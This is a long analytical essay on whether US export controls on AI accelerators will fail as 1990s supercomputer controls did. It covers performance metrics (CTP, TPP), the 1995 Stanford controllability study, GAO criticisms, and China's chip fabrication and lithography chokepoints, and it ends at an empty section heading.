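# Whether AI chip export controls escape the problems that defeated 1990s supercomputer controls

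## The two control regimes and the claim that history will repeat

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. The United States has twice used them to keep powerful computing away from rivals. In the 1990s it required exporters to get government permission to sell supercomputers to countries such as Russia and China, mainly because it feared how their weapons laboratories would use them. Since October 2022 it has required permission to sell China the chips that train and run the most capable AI models. The first controls weakened within about a decade because ordinary computers became as fast as the machines on the control list. People who study export controls disagree about whether the second set will fail in the same way.

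### Licenses and thresholds

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Most American goods don't need one. For those that do, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, where officials consider who is buying and for what purpose. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. A "license exception" is a standing permission that lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying.

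Computers are hard to license because a machine that forecasts the weather can also model a warhead. Regulators have therefore set a performance threshold and required a license for anything faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says the performance rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single figure for each computer. Because the rating is so simple, it gives only an upper limit on how much arithmetic a machine could do if data always arrived on time. It leaves out memory and input and output, which often determine how fast a real job runs.

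### The 1990s regime

The 1990s rules covered what officials called high-performance computers. In 1992 the Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and it raised the threshold repeatedly afterward. From 1996 the threshold also depended on the buyer's country. Sales to Canada, Japan and Western Europe needed no license. In China, Russia, India and Pakistan, sales to military buyers needed a license at much lower computer speeds than sales to civilian buyers did. Sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria faced a presumption of denial.

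*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress, gives the military reasons for the controls. Fast computers help in designing nuclear and conventional weapons, in cryptography (making and breaking codes) and in managing a battlefield. The nuclear worry was that a country that had already tested bombs could feed its test data into simulations, carry out fewer real tests or none, and so hide its progress. The designers of the first atomic bombs had managed with slide rules, so the concern was that supercomputers would help with later, more sophisticated generations of warhead.

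The United States coordinated its controls with allies. CoCom, a committee of NATO countries and later Japan, had coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc since 1949. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member sell what another has refused to sell.

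The rating behind the thresholds was composite theoretical performance, or CTP. An exporter worked it out in three steps, which appear in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001). The exporter first found the rate *R* at which each arithmetic unit in the machine could add or multiply, in millions of operations per second. An adjustment followed for word length, *WL*, the number of bits in the numbers that the unit handled:

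$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}\right)$$

An operation on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. Finally the exporter added up the units, fastest first:

$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2\,TP_2 + \dots + C_n\,TP_n$$

The coefficients *C* discount every unit after the first by an amount that depends on how closely the units are connected. For units that share memory, *C* is 0.75. A machine with four such units, each capable of 100 million 64-bit operations a second, has a CTP of 100 plus three times 75, or 325 MTOPS.

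Under a provision that proved important, exporters did not add together the performance of machines joined only by an ordinary local network. A hundred of those 325-MTOPS machines, wired together in one room, therefore counted for licensing purposes as separate 325-MTOPS machines.

### The regime begun in 2022

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done in parallel. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this work, with many arithmetic units running at once. Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a kind of chip originally used to draw images) and Huawei's Ascend chips are both accelerators. The arithmetic units sit idle whenever data arrive late, so manufacturers mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM),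 right beside the accelerator.

Even so, no single chip is nearly fast enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would need more than a thousand years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 39 days, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at their peak. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster, a group of chips or computers working on one job. The chips have to exchange partial results throughout the job, over links called the interconnect. If the interconnect is slow, even fast chips spend time waiting for those results.

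Clusters have grown because demand for computing rose faster than chips improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing used for notable AI models doubled roughly every six months over the preceding 13 years. The computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more money on more chips.

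The October 2022 rules aim to keep China from assembling such clusters. They cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers, the equipment for manufacturing advanced chips, and some of the help that Americans can give to chip production in China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rules a year later, it cited weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons systems, which were also concerns in the 1990s. It added high-tech surveillance and said that AI models could be used to improve all of these. Officials reviewed most license applications for China under a presumption of denial, for civilian buyers as well as military ones. The controls have since loosened somewhat, and in December 2025 President Trump decided to approve licenses for certain advanced chips, a decision that Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) defends.

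The current rating is total processing performance, or TPP, and it is simpler than CTP. Accelerators spend their time on one compound step, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which the industry counts as two operations. An exporter takes the chip's peak number of these steps per second, in trillions, and calculates:

$$TPP = 2 \times \text{steps per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 2023 rule sets 4,800 as the main threshold for data-center chips. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters,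 is at least 5.92. A chip of 200 square millimeters with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 8, so it needs a license.

AI developers have moved toward shorter numbers, which chips can process faster. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bit length has the same TPP. TPP is narrower than CTP was because it rates a single chip rather than a whole machine, so it doesn't measure how well a buyer can make many chips work together.

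### The case that the precedent applies

In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis argues that chip controls will fail as the old computer controls did. Lewis republished it as *H200: A Perspective on Export Control Failures (Again)* during the debate over sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia accelerator. In Lewis's account, three things went wrong in the 1990s. Buyers got around the thresholds by combining chips slow enough to fall below them. Chips kept improving, so officials had to keep revising the thresholds to match what foreign sellers could offer. And the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, which Lewis now ranks third in the world by production. "The same is true today," Lewis writes, and the likely result is a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry.

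Lewis's essay discusses the computer case alongside several others. When the United States blocked exports of satellite parts to China, European firms developed their own and advertised satellites as free of American export rules. Turkey built a drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. Lewis acknowledges a few successes, such as designs for parts of military jet engines, where the controls covered the know-how as well as the product. Lewis also accepts that controls can make a rival's programs more expensive and its products worse, but doubts that the effect is ever large enough to justify the damage to American firms.

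The official record supports Lewis on the first two points. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount a congressional investigation which found that Chinese users were clustering lower-end machines to gain speed. They also put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. When the government abandoned CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the formula lumped cheap off-the-shelf systems together with special-order supercomputers. The third point is harder to establish, because Lewis doesn't estimate what China would have spent on chips without the controls, and governments have many other reasons to want a chip industry.

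Historians disagree about whether the wider Cold War controls worked. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, and that the Soviets fell behind because their economy could not absorb what they got. Chinese firms absorb foreign technology well and build on it, so the same leaks would do more harm now. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes nearly the opposite, that CoCom by and large worked even though officials complained for decades that it was failing. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as working. Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, note that by the 1970s the main American goal was to stay at least one technological generation ahead, which a regime can achieve even if it leaks a great deal.

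### The case that AI chips are different

The opposing argument starts from the nature of AI computing. Sastry and colleagues made an influential early version of it in 2024, when they named four properties that make computing easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

- **It is detectable.** A large cluster needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
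- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. A published algorithm, by contrast, can be copied endlessly at almost no cost.
- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.
- **Few firms can supply it.** One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design.

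Later writers repeat the argument but worry more about how long it will hold. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates all four properties. Ansari repeats the first three and warns that the period of concentrated manufacturing is ending, while the technical tools for enforcing rules on the chips themselves are still years away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that the controls' effectiveness depends on reliable ways of checking that buyers comply. Sastry and colleagues warned from the start that owners can hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites, and that the supply chain may not stay so narrow.

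Sastry and colleagues compare computing with data, algorithms and talent, but not AI chips with the computers of the 1990s, so their argument does not fully answer the claim that history will repeat. Some of the four properties distinguish AI chips from those older machines better than others. Supercomputers were also physical objects that an owner could lock up, and they had an official speed rating, but the controls still failed. Their supply was concentrated at first too. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that only a few supercomputers existed before the 1990s and that American firms had made almost all of them. That concentration stopped mattering once buyers could get similar results from ordinary processors that many firms sold. Whether AI chip controls avoid the same fate therefore depends largely on whether buyers can find a similar way around TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, and on whether a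 cluster that draws as much power as a town is really harder to hide than a room full of workstations.

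## How controllability was measured in the 1990s and why the thresholds gave way

Personal computers were the first machines that American officials gave up trying to control. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries until the mid-1980s. By then manufacturers around the world were making small machines by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department let exporters sell models such as IBM's PC-XT freely. Supercomputers were still so rare that from 1984 to 1991 the agreement between the United States and Japan named the machines it covered, which were the ten or so fastest.

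When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the export limits because the company's workstations (powerful computers for engineers and designers) now counted as supercomputers. Officials needed a way to decide which machines they could still control, so in 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to develop one at Stanford University. The team had about three months, and its method became a main basis for the rules that took effect in January 1996.

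### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that it makes sense to license fast computers only if three things are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers. Without them, nobody can solve these problems, or can solve them only in a badly degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
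3. Fast computers have features that allow governments to control them.

If no military problems require supercomputers, or no adversary can tackle those problems, export controls have no purpose. For example, a country gains little from designing an advanced fighter on a supercomputer if its factories can't build the plane. Even when controls have a purpose, they can't achieve it if the machines are uncontrollable.

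To find out which problems needed fast computers, researchers asked military engineers and scientists for the slowest computer on which they could still do a given job. The answers were somewhat subjective, because most people who use computers for a living want a faster one and have never thought about the slowest they could tolerate. The answer often depended on a deadline. If a codebreaker needs to find a key within 24 hours, a machine that takes a week is of little use.

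The minimum computing power a job needs doesn't rise over time, and it tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Engineers take on bigger versions of a problem when they get bigger computers, but they can still solve the original version on the original machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the much-cited example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Once ordinary computers passed that speed, export controls could no longer deny anyone the computing power needed to design a comparable aircraft.

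### The gap in which a threshold can work

A computer counted as controllable if governments and vendors could regulate its export and use without spending too much time, effort or money. Controls could work without stopping every sale if they made barred buyers pay more, wait longer, go without the vendor's help, run a high risk of detection or settle for a worse method. Controllability is a matter of degree, ranging from custom-built supercomputers, which are highly controllable, to personal computers, which are barely controllable at all. The lower bound of controllability falls between them, at the speed of the fastest machine that governments can't control.

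If countries of concern already had faster computers or could build them, those computers could also set the lower bound. In 1995 their computers were generally not faster, although Chinese, Indian and Russian institutes were building machines from Western processors.

A useful threshold has to lie above the lower bound and below the speed of the fastest machines on sale. Suppose the lower bound in mid-1995 was 4,500 MTOPS. A full-sized Cray C90, a leading supercomputer at the time, was rated at 21,125. With a threshold of 3,000, exporters would have applied for licenses to sell machines that a barred buyer could get anyway. With a threshold of 25,000, the C90 would have needed no license. With a threshold of 10,000, refusing a license would have denied the buyer a machine it could not otherwise get.

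As ordinary computers improve, the lower bound rises. If it ever reaches the speed of the fastest machines on sale, no threshold can work, because even those machines can't be controlled. Goodman and colleagues thought this could happen if the industry stopped building powerful individual machines from proprietary technology and instead sold uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine.

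Controls can also lose their purpose while the gap is still wide. A threshold protects only those military jobs whose minimum requirement lies above it. If the lower bound has risen above the requirements of every job that matters, officials may still be able to keep the fastest machines from an adversary, but the adversary doesn't need them. The authors therefore wanted officials to look at where the requirements of military jobs clustered, because raising a threshold from just below a cluster to just above it would give up all of those jobs at once.

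### Six factors that make a computer hard to control

Where the lower bound lies depends on how easily governments and vendors can follow a machine after its sale. The authors listed six factors that affect this:

- Size: large machines are harder to move, and they tend to need special cooling, power supplies and rooms. Small ones can run in an ordinary office.
- Age: when manufacturers replace a model every year or two, an extensive second-hand market appears two to three years after its launch. Vendors then may not know who has the old machines. One maker of high-end computers said that customers removed half of its systems within four years of installation.
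- Scalability: this is the ease with which an owner can add processors and memory. A buyer can order a small version that needs no license and enlarge it later. Vendors relied on their service technicians to notice such things, so a machine that owners could upgrade by themselves was much harder to watch.
- Units in the field: a vendor can easily know where a dozen machines are, but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of the number at which tracking becomes difficult ran from about 200 to several thousand.
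- Dealer network: a manufacturer that ships straight to its customers knows who they are. One that sells in bulk to dealers may not know where each machine ended up.
- Entry price: the cheaper the smallest version, the more buyers there are. The authors put a crucial marketing threshold at about half a million dollars, because many university and company departments could spend that much on their own authority. Systems that started at $100,000 to $200,000 had a larger market still.

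These factors reinforce one another, as the Challenge computers from Silicon Graphics showed. In March 1994 a two-processor PowerChallenge cost $128,000 and an 18-processor one cost $1.2 million. A buyer could start with a machine close to the smaller one and upgrade it to the larger, so the main obstacle to getting a fast machine was money. Silicon Graphics had several thousand Challenge machines in the field and sold them through a large network of other companies. It was confident that it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each one now contained, and therefore how fast it was.

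Goodman and colleagues judged that the Challenge series and the Cray CS6400 were the most powerful uncontrollable systems of mid-1995. The CS6400 held up to 64 processors, and its owner could add processors without turning it off. Models that cost over $10 million and had only handfuls or dozens of installations remained controllable. They still needed special technology or extensive expert help from the vendor.

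The six factors don't combine into a score, so the authors turned them into a forecast with a rule of thumb that a machine of this type becomes uncontrollable about two years after the vendor first ships it. By then enough units are in the field, and a second-hand market is forming. They admitted that two years might be too long. Workstation vendors often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in that period, so some models might become uncontrollable after only one year.

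They also chose not to base the lower bound on networks of linked workstations. They accepted that most such networks were uncontrollable, but thought them too slow at many kinds of work to be treated as equivalent to a single machine with the same total speed.

### What the test showed in 1995

The result was a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The forecast was that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The near-term part required little guesswork because, under the two-year rule, vendors were introducing in 1995 the machines that would become uncontrollable in 1997. If the true delay was one year, those machines would become uncontrollable in 1996.

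The authors plotted the minimum computing requirements of roughly 600 military research, design and testing tasks. Many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and export controls could no longer protect those. They included essentially all of the basic work in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, which officials had long given as the main reasons for controlling supercomputers. A lack of fast machines could still hinder more demanding nuclear work, such as developing second-generation weapons.

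Some jobs still required more computing power than the lower bound. One group began at around 7,000 MTOPS and included work on underwater acoustic sensors and radar imaging. Another began at around 10,000 MTOPS and included weather forecasting for military operations. Controls generally looked more promising for military operations than for weapons design, because a computer aboard a ship or an aircraft has to be small and rugged as well as fast, and often has to give answers in real time.

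At least 250 installations worldwide also had computers faster than the lower bound, so there was still something to control. The study concluded that all three premises held in the short term, though less strongly than during the Cold War. A threshold of up to 7,000 MTOPS would release very few applications that uncontrollable machines couldn't already run, while one between 7,000 and 10,000 would release several important ones. It recommended a new review at least once a year, because few detailed projections about computers would stay accurate much longer.

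### The thresholds from 1991 to 2002

The government's thresholds rose nearly a thousandfold in eleven years. The first two figures in the table come from Goodman and colleagues, and the later ones from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The figures from 1996 onward are for the group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and until 2000 they applied only to civilian buyers there.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous threshold |
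|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The 1996 figure of 7,000 MTOPS followed the Stanford analysis closely, falling above the lower bound and just below the first group of demanding military applications. But the government set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level at which control was possible according to the analysis. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programs for Congress, asked officials why. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), they could neither explain the figure nor provide documents showing how they had reached it. GAO's witness later told a Senate subcommittee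 that officials had described the choice as conservative.

The rate of increase after 1996 is easy to work out. From January 1996 to March 2002 is 74 months, and over that time the threshold rose from 7,000 to 190,000:

$$\frac{190{,}000}{7{,}000} \approx 27.1 \qquad \log_2 27.1 \approx 4.76 \qquad \frac{74}{4.76} \approx 15.5$$

The threshold therefore doubled 4.76 times, or once every 15 to 16 months on average. Officials at the time often cited Moore's law, which they took to mean that chip performance doubles every 18 months. At that pace, the threshold would have reached only about 121,000 by March 2002. The threshold could rise faster than chips improved because it applied to whole machines, and vendors were putting more chips into each one. In the first half of the 1990s, the number of processors in commercial machines that shared a single memory grew from 2 to as many as 64.

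The increase was very uneven. The civilian threshold didn't change for three and a half years after January 1996, and the entire 27-fold increase came in the 32 months from July 1999. If the Stanford forecast was right, the lower bound passed 7,000 MTOPS in 1997, and for the next two years the government required licenses for some machines it could not control. The forecast put the lower bound above 16,000 by the end of the decade, when the newest announced threshold was still 12,300. The January 2001 increase then raised the threshold far above any level the forecast gave for the 1990s.

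By the last increase, officials were adjusting the threshold to fit a commercial product, much as the Silicon Graphics employee had asked in 1993. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Intel's new Itanium chip reportedly prompted the increase. One Itanium had a rating of 6,500 MTOPS, almost as much as the 1996 threshold for a whole computer. The government set the new threshold at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the rating of a popular type of server with 32 Itaniums.

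The thresholds aren't independent evidence of what was controllable, because officials set them under pressure from computer companies that wanted to sell more. But the increases fit the mechanism Goodman and colleagues described. Commercial demand led to powerful computers that were smaller, cheaper, easier to upgrade and sold in larger numbers. Each of those changes helped ordinary customers and made the machines harder to control.

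The fastest computers remained far faster than ordinary machines. In January 2005 IBM's record-holding machine performed 92 trillion operations a second, very roughly 92 million MTOPS, or nearly 500 times the threshold then in force. But the controls no longer rested on a convincing list of things that an adversary could do only with a machine above the threshold. Record-breaking speeds were also becoming less exclusive than they looked. As early as 1995, nearly all large parallel machines used technology that manufacturers had developed mainly for workstations.

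### The follow-up study and the dispute over evidence

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (April 1998) repeated the earlier Stanford analysis and concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It found plenty of military uses for fast computers, but few that satisfied all three premises at once. The application had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it successfully, and the work had to suffer severely without computers that governments could still control.

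GAO examined the 1995 study the same year, after American computers had turned up in Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories. It objected that the study contained no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were available worldwide and uncontrollable, and that it gave only vague cut-offs for its six factors, such as a range from 200 to several thousand units. The study also called the cost of preventing leaks no longer tolerable but never estimated it, according to GAO. Finally, GAO objected that the study covered only American uses of fast computers, although the government had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use them for military purposes.

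If, under the definition, a computer is uncontrollable whenever control costs more than people will tolerate, a government can make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to spend money on controlling it. Senator Thad Cochran raised this objection with GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, at a September 1998 hearing (U.S. Senate, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). Johnson agreed that one could read the definition that way. He didn't reject the definition, but he wanted to see figures for the cost of control and a comparison of that cost with the risk.

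GAO's staff also said the authors had responded to the criticism by maintaining that their information, together with the theory behind it, was enough to support their conclusion. But one of Johnson's colleagues said they had admitted that their finding for machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS did not fully meet their definition of "uncontrollable". On foreign military uses, the lead author answered that the US government didn't systematically collect the necessary data. GAO accepted this, and the 1995 study had itself recommended collecting better data.

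At the same hearing, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, provided some of the missing numbers. He testified that vendors had sold thousands of computers rated at 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand at 5,000 to 10,000, and some hundreds above 10,000. These figures support the view that the lower bound had risen, but its level depends on the cut-offs that GAO had criticized as vague. If tracking fails at several thousand units, the lower bound in 1998 was roughly 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS. If it fails at 200, even machines above 10,000 were becoming too numerous to control. Reinsch's figures also combine the sales of all vendors, whereas the companies had estimated how many units a single vendor could track.

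GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what made a computer available. GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales of these machines abroad. The few Japanese and European competitors were under similar export controls, and China, India and Russia built only limited machines of their own. A Chinese buyer therefore could not readily get, without restrictions, a computer above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign source. If such machines were still spreading worldwide, this was partly because the United States allowed it.

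Reinsch told the U.S. Senate hearing that this thinking was out of date. Thousands of American-made computers were already in Europe and Asia, many governments there did not restrict their resale, and buyers could order some second-hand machines over the internet. Stopping the flow would require restricting sales to America's closest allies as well. Reinsch's argument is the stronger one for the 1990s. American dominance of the market gave Washington power over the first sale, but the six factors mostly concern what happens afterward.

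GAO had a stronger case about the military risk. In June 1998 the Energy Department finished its own study of how other countries could use fast computers in nuclear weapons programs. It concluded that China's program stood to benefit the most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just carried out underground tests, and the data could perhaps help them make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The 1996 rules let civilian buyers in all three countries have such machines without a license. This shows that officials had loosened the rules without first working out how much harm the loss of control might do, though it doesn't show that the machines were controllable. Greater potential harm would have justified spending more on enforcement.

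The House of Representatives held its own investigation under Representative Christopher Cox. As McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize it, the Cox Committee's public report of May 1999 criticized the policy as a whole. The committee found that Chinese buyers had circumvented the controls and that American officials had not properly monitored or enforced them. It wanted a yearly assessment of the threat from computer exports to China, and tests of whether buyers could combine the computers that companies proposed to export. A supporter of controls can read these findings as evidence of poor enforcement, while a skeptic can read them as proof that the machines were uncontrollable.

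McLoughlin and Fergusson noted in 2006 that American law and regulation still did not define "widely available" or "controllable", even though presidents had relied on these ideas to justify repeated increases in the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reviewed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS and again found the official justification inadequate. President Clinton had already gone further than most of the critics in January 2001, when he supported ending the controls on these computers altogether on the grounds that no meaningful standard for them existed. He kept the controls only because a 1997 law required it.

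GAO's criticisms cast doubt on the exact figure of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, but not on the direction of change. GAO agreed that rapid progress was making computers harder to control, and it did not propose a different lower bound. The six factors are therefore still a useful checklist, and some of them suggest that AI chips are hard to control. A single chip is far smaller than a supercomputer. Even the most optimistic computer vendors of the 1990s expected to lose track of units once there were several thousand, and Amazon's cluster alone contains 20,000 H100 chips. The small number of companies that can make AI chips favors control, but Goodman and colleagues mentioned the number of sources in their summary without including it among the six factors.

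## Who can make the chips

The processors inside a 1990s parallel computer were easy to buy. Transputers, for example, were British microprocessors that engineers could wire together in large numbers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, put the number made so far at over a million. Customers bought more than 250,000 a year. A dozen or more vendors also sold about half a million workstations a year. A suitcase could hold hundreds of these processors.

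China, India and Russia could build fast computers without making their own processors. An Indian center, C-DAC, was already producing a parallel computer from transputers. Russian factories had the skills to make and assemble the circuit boards. Hewlett-Packard opened a workstation factory in Shanghai in 1990.

Russia could not have made the processors itself, because its factories couldn't reliably produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western manufacturers were putting over a million on each chip. Goodman and colleagues judged in the 1994 paper that the technology for manufacturing chips was still controllable and should be "a high control priority". But withholding that technology did little to stop Russians from getting fast workstations, because Western factories sold their output so widely, and the main obstacle for Russian buyers was money.

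The controls on AI chips prohibit Chinese firms from buying the most advanced accelerators, having such chips made abroad, or importing the best machines for making them at home. China's manufacturing gap is much smaller than Russia's was. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into a square millimeter as SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Russian chips of the early 1990s had less than a thirtieth as many transistors as Western ones. But China's gap matters more than Russia's did because China can't freely buy the better chips.

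### Design and fabrication

Several companies contribute to an accelerator. One designs the circuits, and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, prints them onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Memory makers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant mounts dies and memory side by side on a densely wired base.

Design is a weak chokepoint, despite Nvidia's dominance of the market. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of factory capacity a more immediate problem for China than any lack of design skill. A good design is not enough, though. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips, and American rules forbid Chinese firms to have advanced AI chips made at TSMC or any other foreign foundry, as McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, explains. (McGuire, a former US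 official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the controls.)

Nvidia's software is harder to replace than its hardware. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. The controls may shrink this advantage, because Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to use Ascends and find the faults that Huawei needs to fix.

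Fabrication is a much stronger chokepoint. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines can print the features of a "28-nanometer" chip, a generation from around 2011, in one exposure. To reach the 7-nanometer generation, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, which raises the cost, slows production and adds opportunities for error.

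Errors are especially expensive for AI chips because the dies are large. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies, or yield, shrinks exponentially with area:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

*D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, a production line makes dies the size of a Huawei phone chip, 137 square millimeters, and 70 percent of them work. If the same line made 800-square-millimeter dies, only about 12 percent would work, since 0.70 to the power of 800/137 is 0.12.

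Huawei appears to have designed its latest chip to reduce the problem of low yields on large dies. The Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, combined two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400. At the same assumed defect rate, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18 percent to 35 percent. But the 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that SMIC had made few or none of the 910C's dies.

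SMIC can partly make up for poor yields by processing more wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expected it to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that even a 20 percent yield would allow millions of Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis also thought Huawei's own factories might match SMIC's capacity by 2026. There was little sign of this by August 2026, when James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometer-class foundry. SMIC was running at 93.7 percent of capacity, and fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for its advanced production.

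### Lithography machines

The narrowest chokepoint is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, against 193 for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it can print much smaller features in a single exposure. ASML still has no competitor in EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) recounts that the United States began urging the Dutch government in 2018 to block their sale to SMIC, which would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted controls on chipmaking tools similar to the American ones of October 2022, though the allies still disagree about how much to restrict.

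China has built an EUV prototype, but it had produced no chips by August 2026 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main difficulties. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's effort to ASML's in 2004, fifteen years before the blocked delivery to SMIC. China may need less time than ASML did, because it knows the method works and can hire experienced engineers.

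Chinese engineers have made faster progress with DUV. ASML has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, which SMIC uses to make its best chips. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce these machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. About a month later, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cited a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing them, with the first machines due at SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers within the year. ASML's share price fell more than 7 percent in a day on the news.

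The forecast could still be right about commercial scale. The Chinese program aims for five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known lithography company, claims Chinese suppliers provide over 90 percent of the key components in its machines for printing wafers. The figure is the company's own, and a foreign supplier of one missing component could still hold up production. But the chokepoint on DUV machines is clearly weaker than it looked at the start of 2026. The chokepoint on EUV machines has changed much less, and Epoch AI expects it to keep SMIC at the 5-nanometer level or worse for the rest of the decade.

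### Memory and packaging

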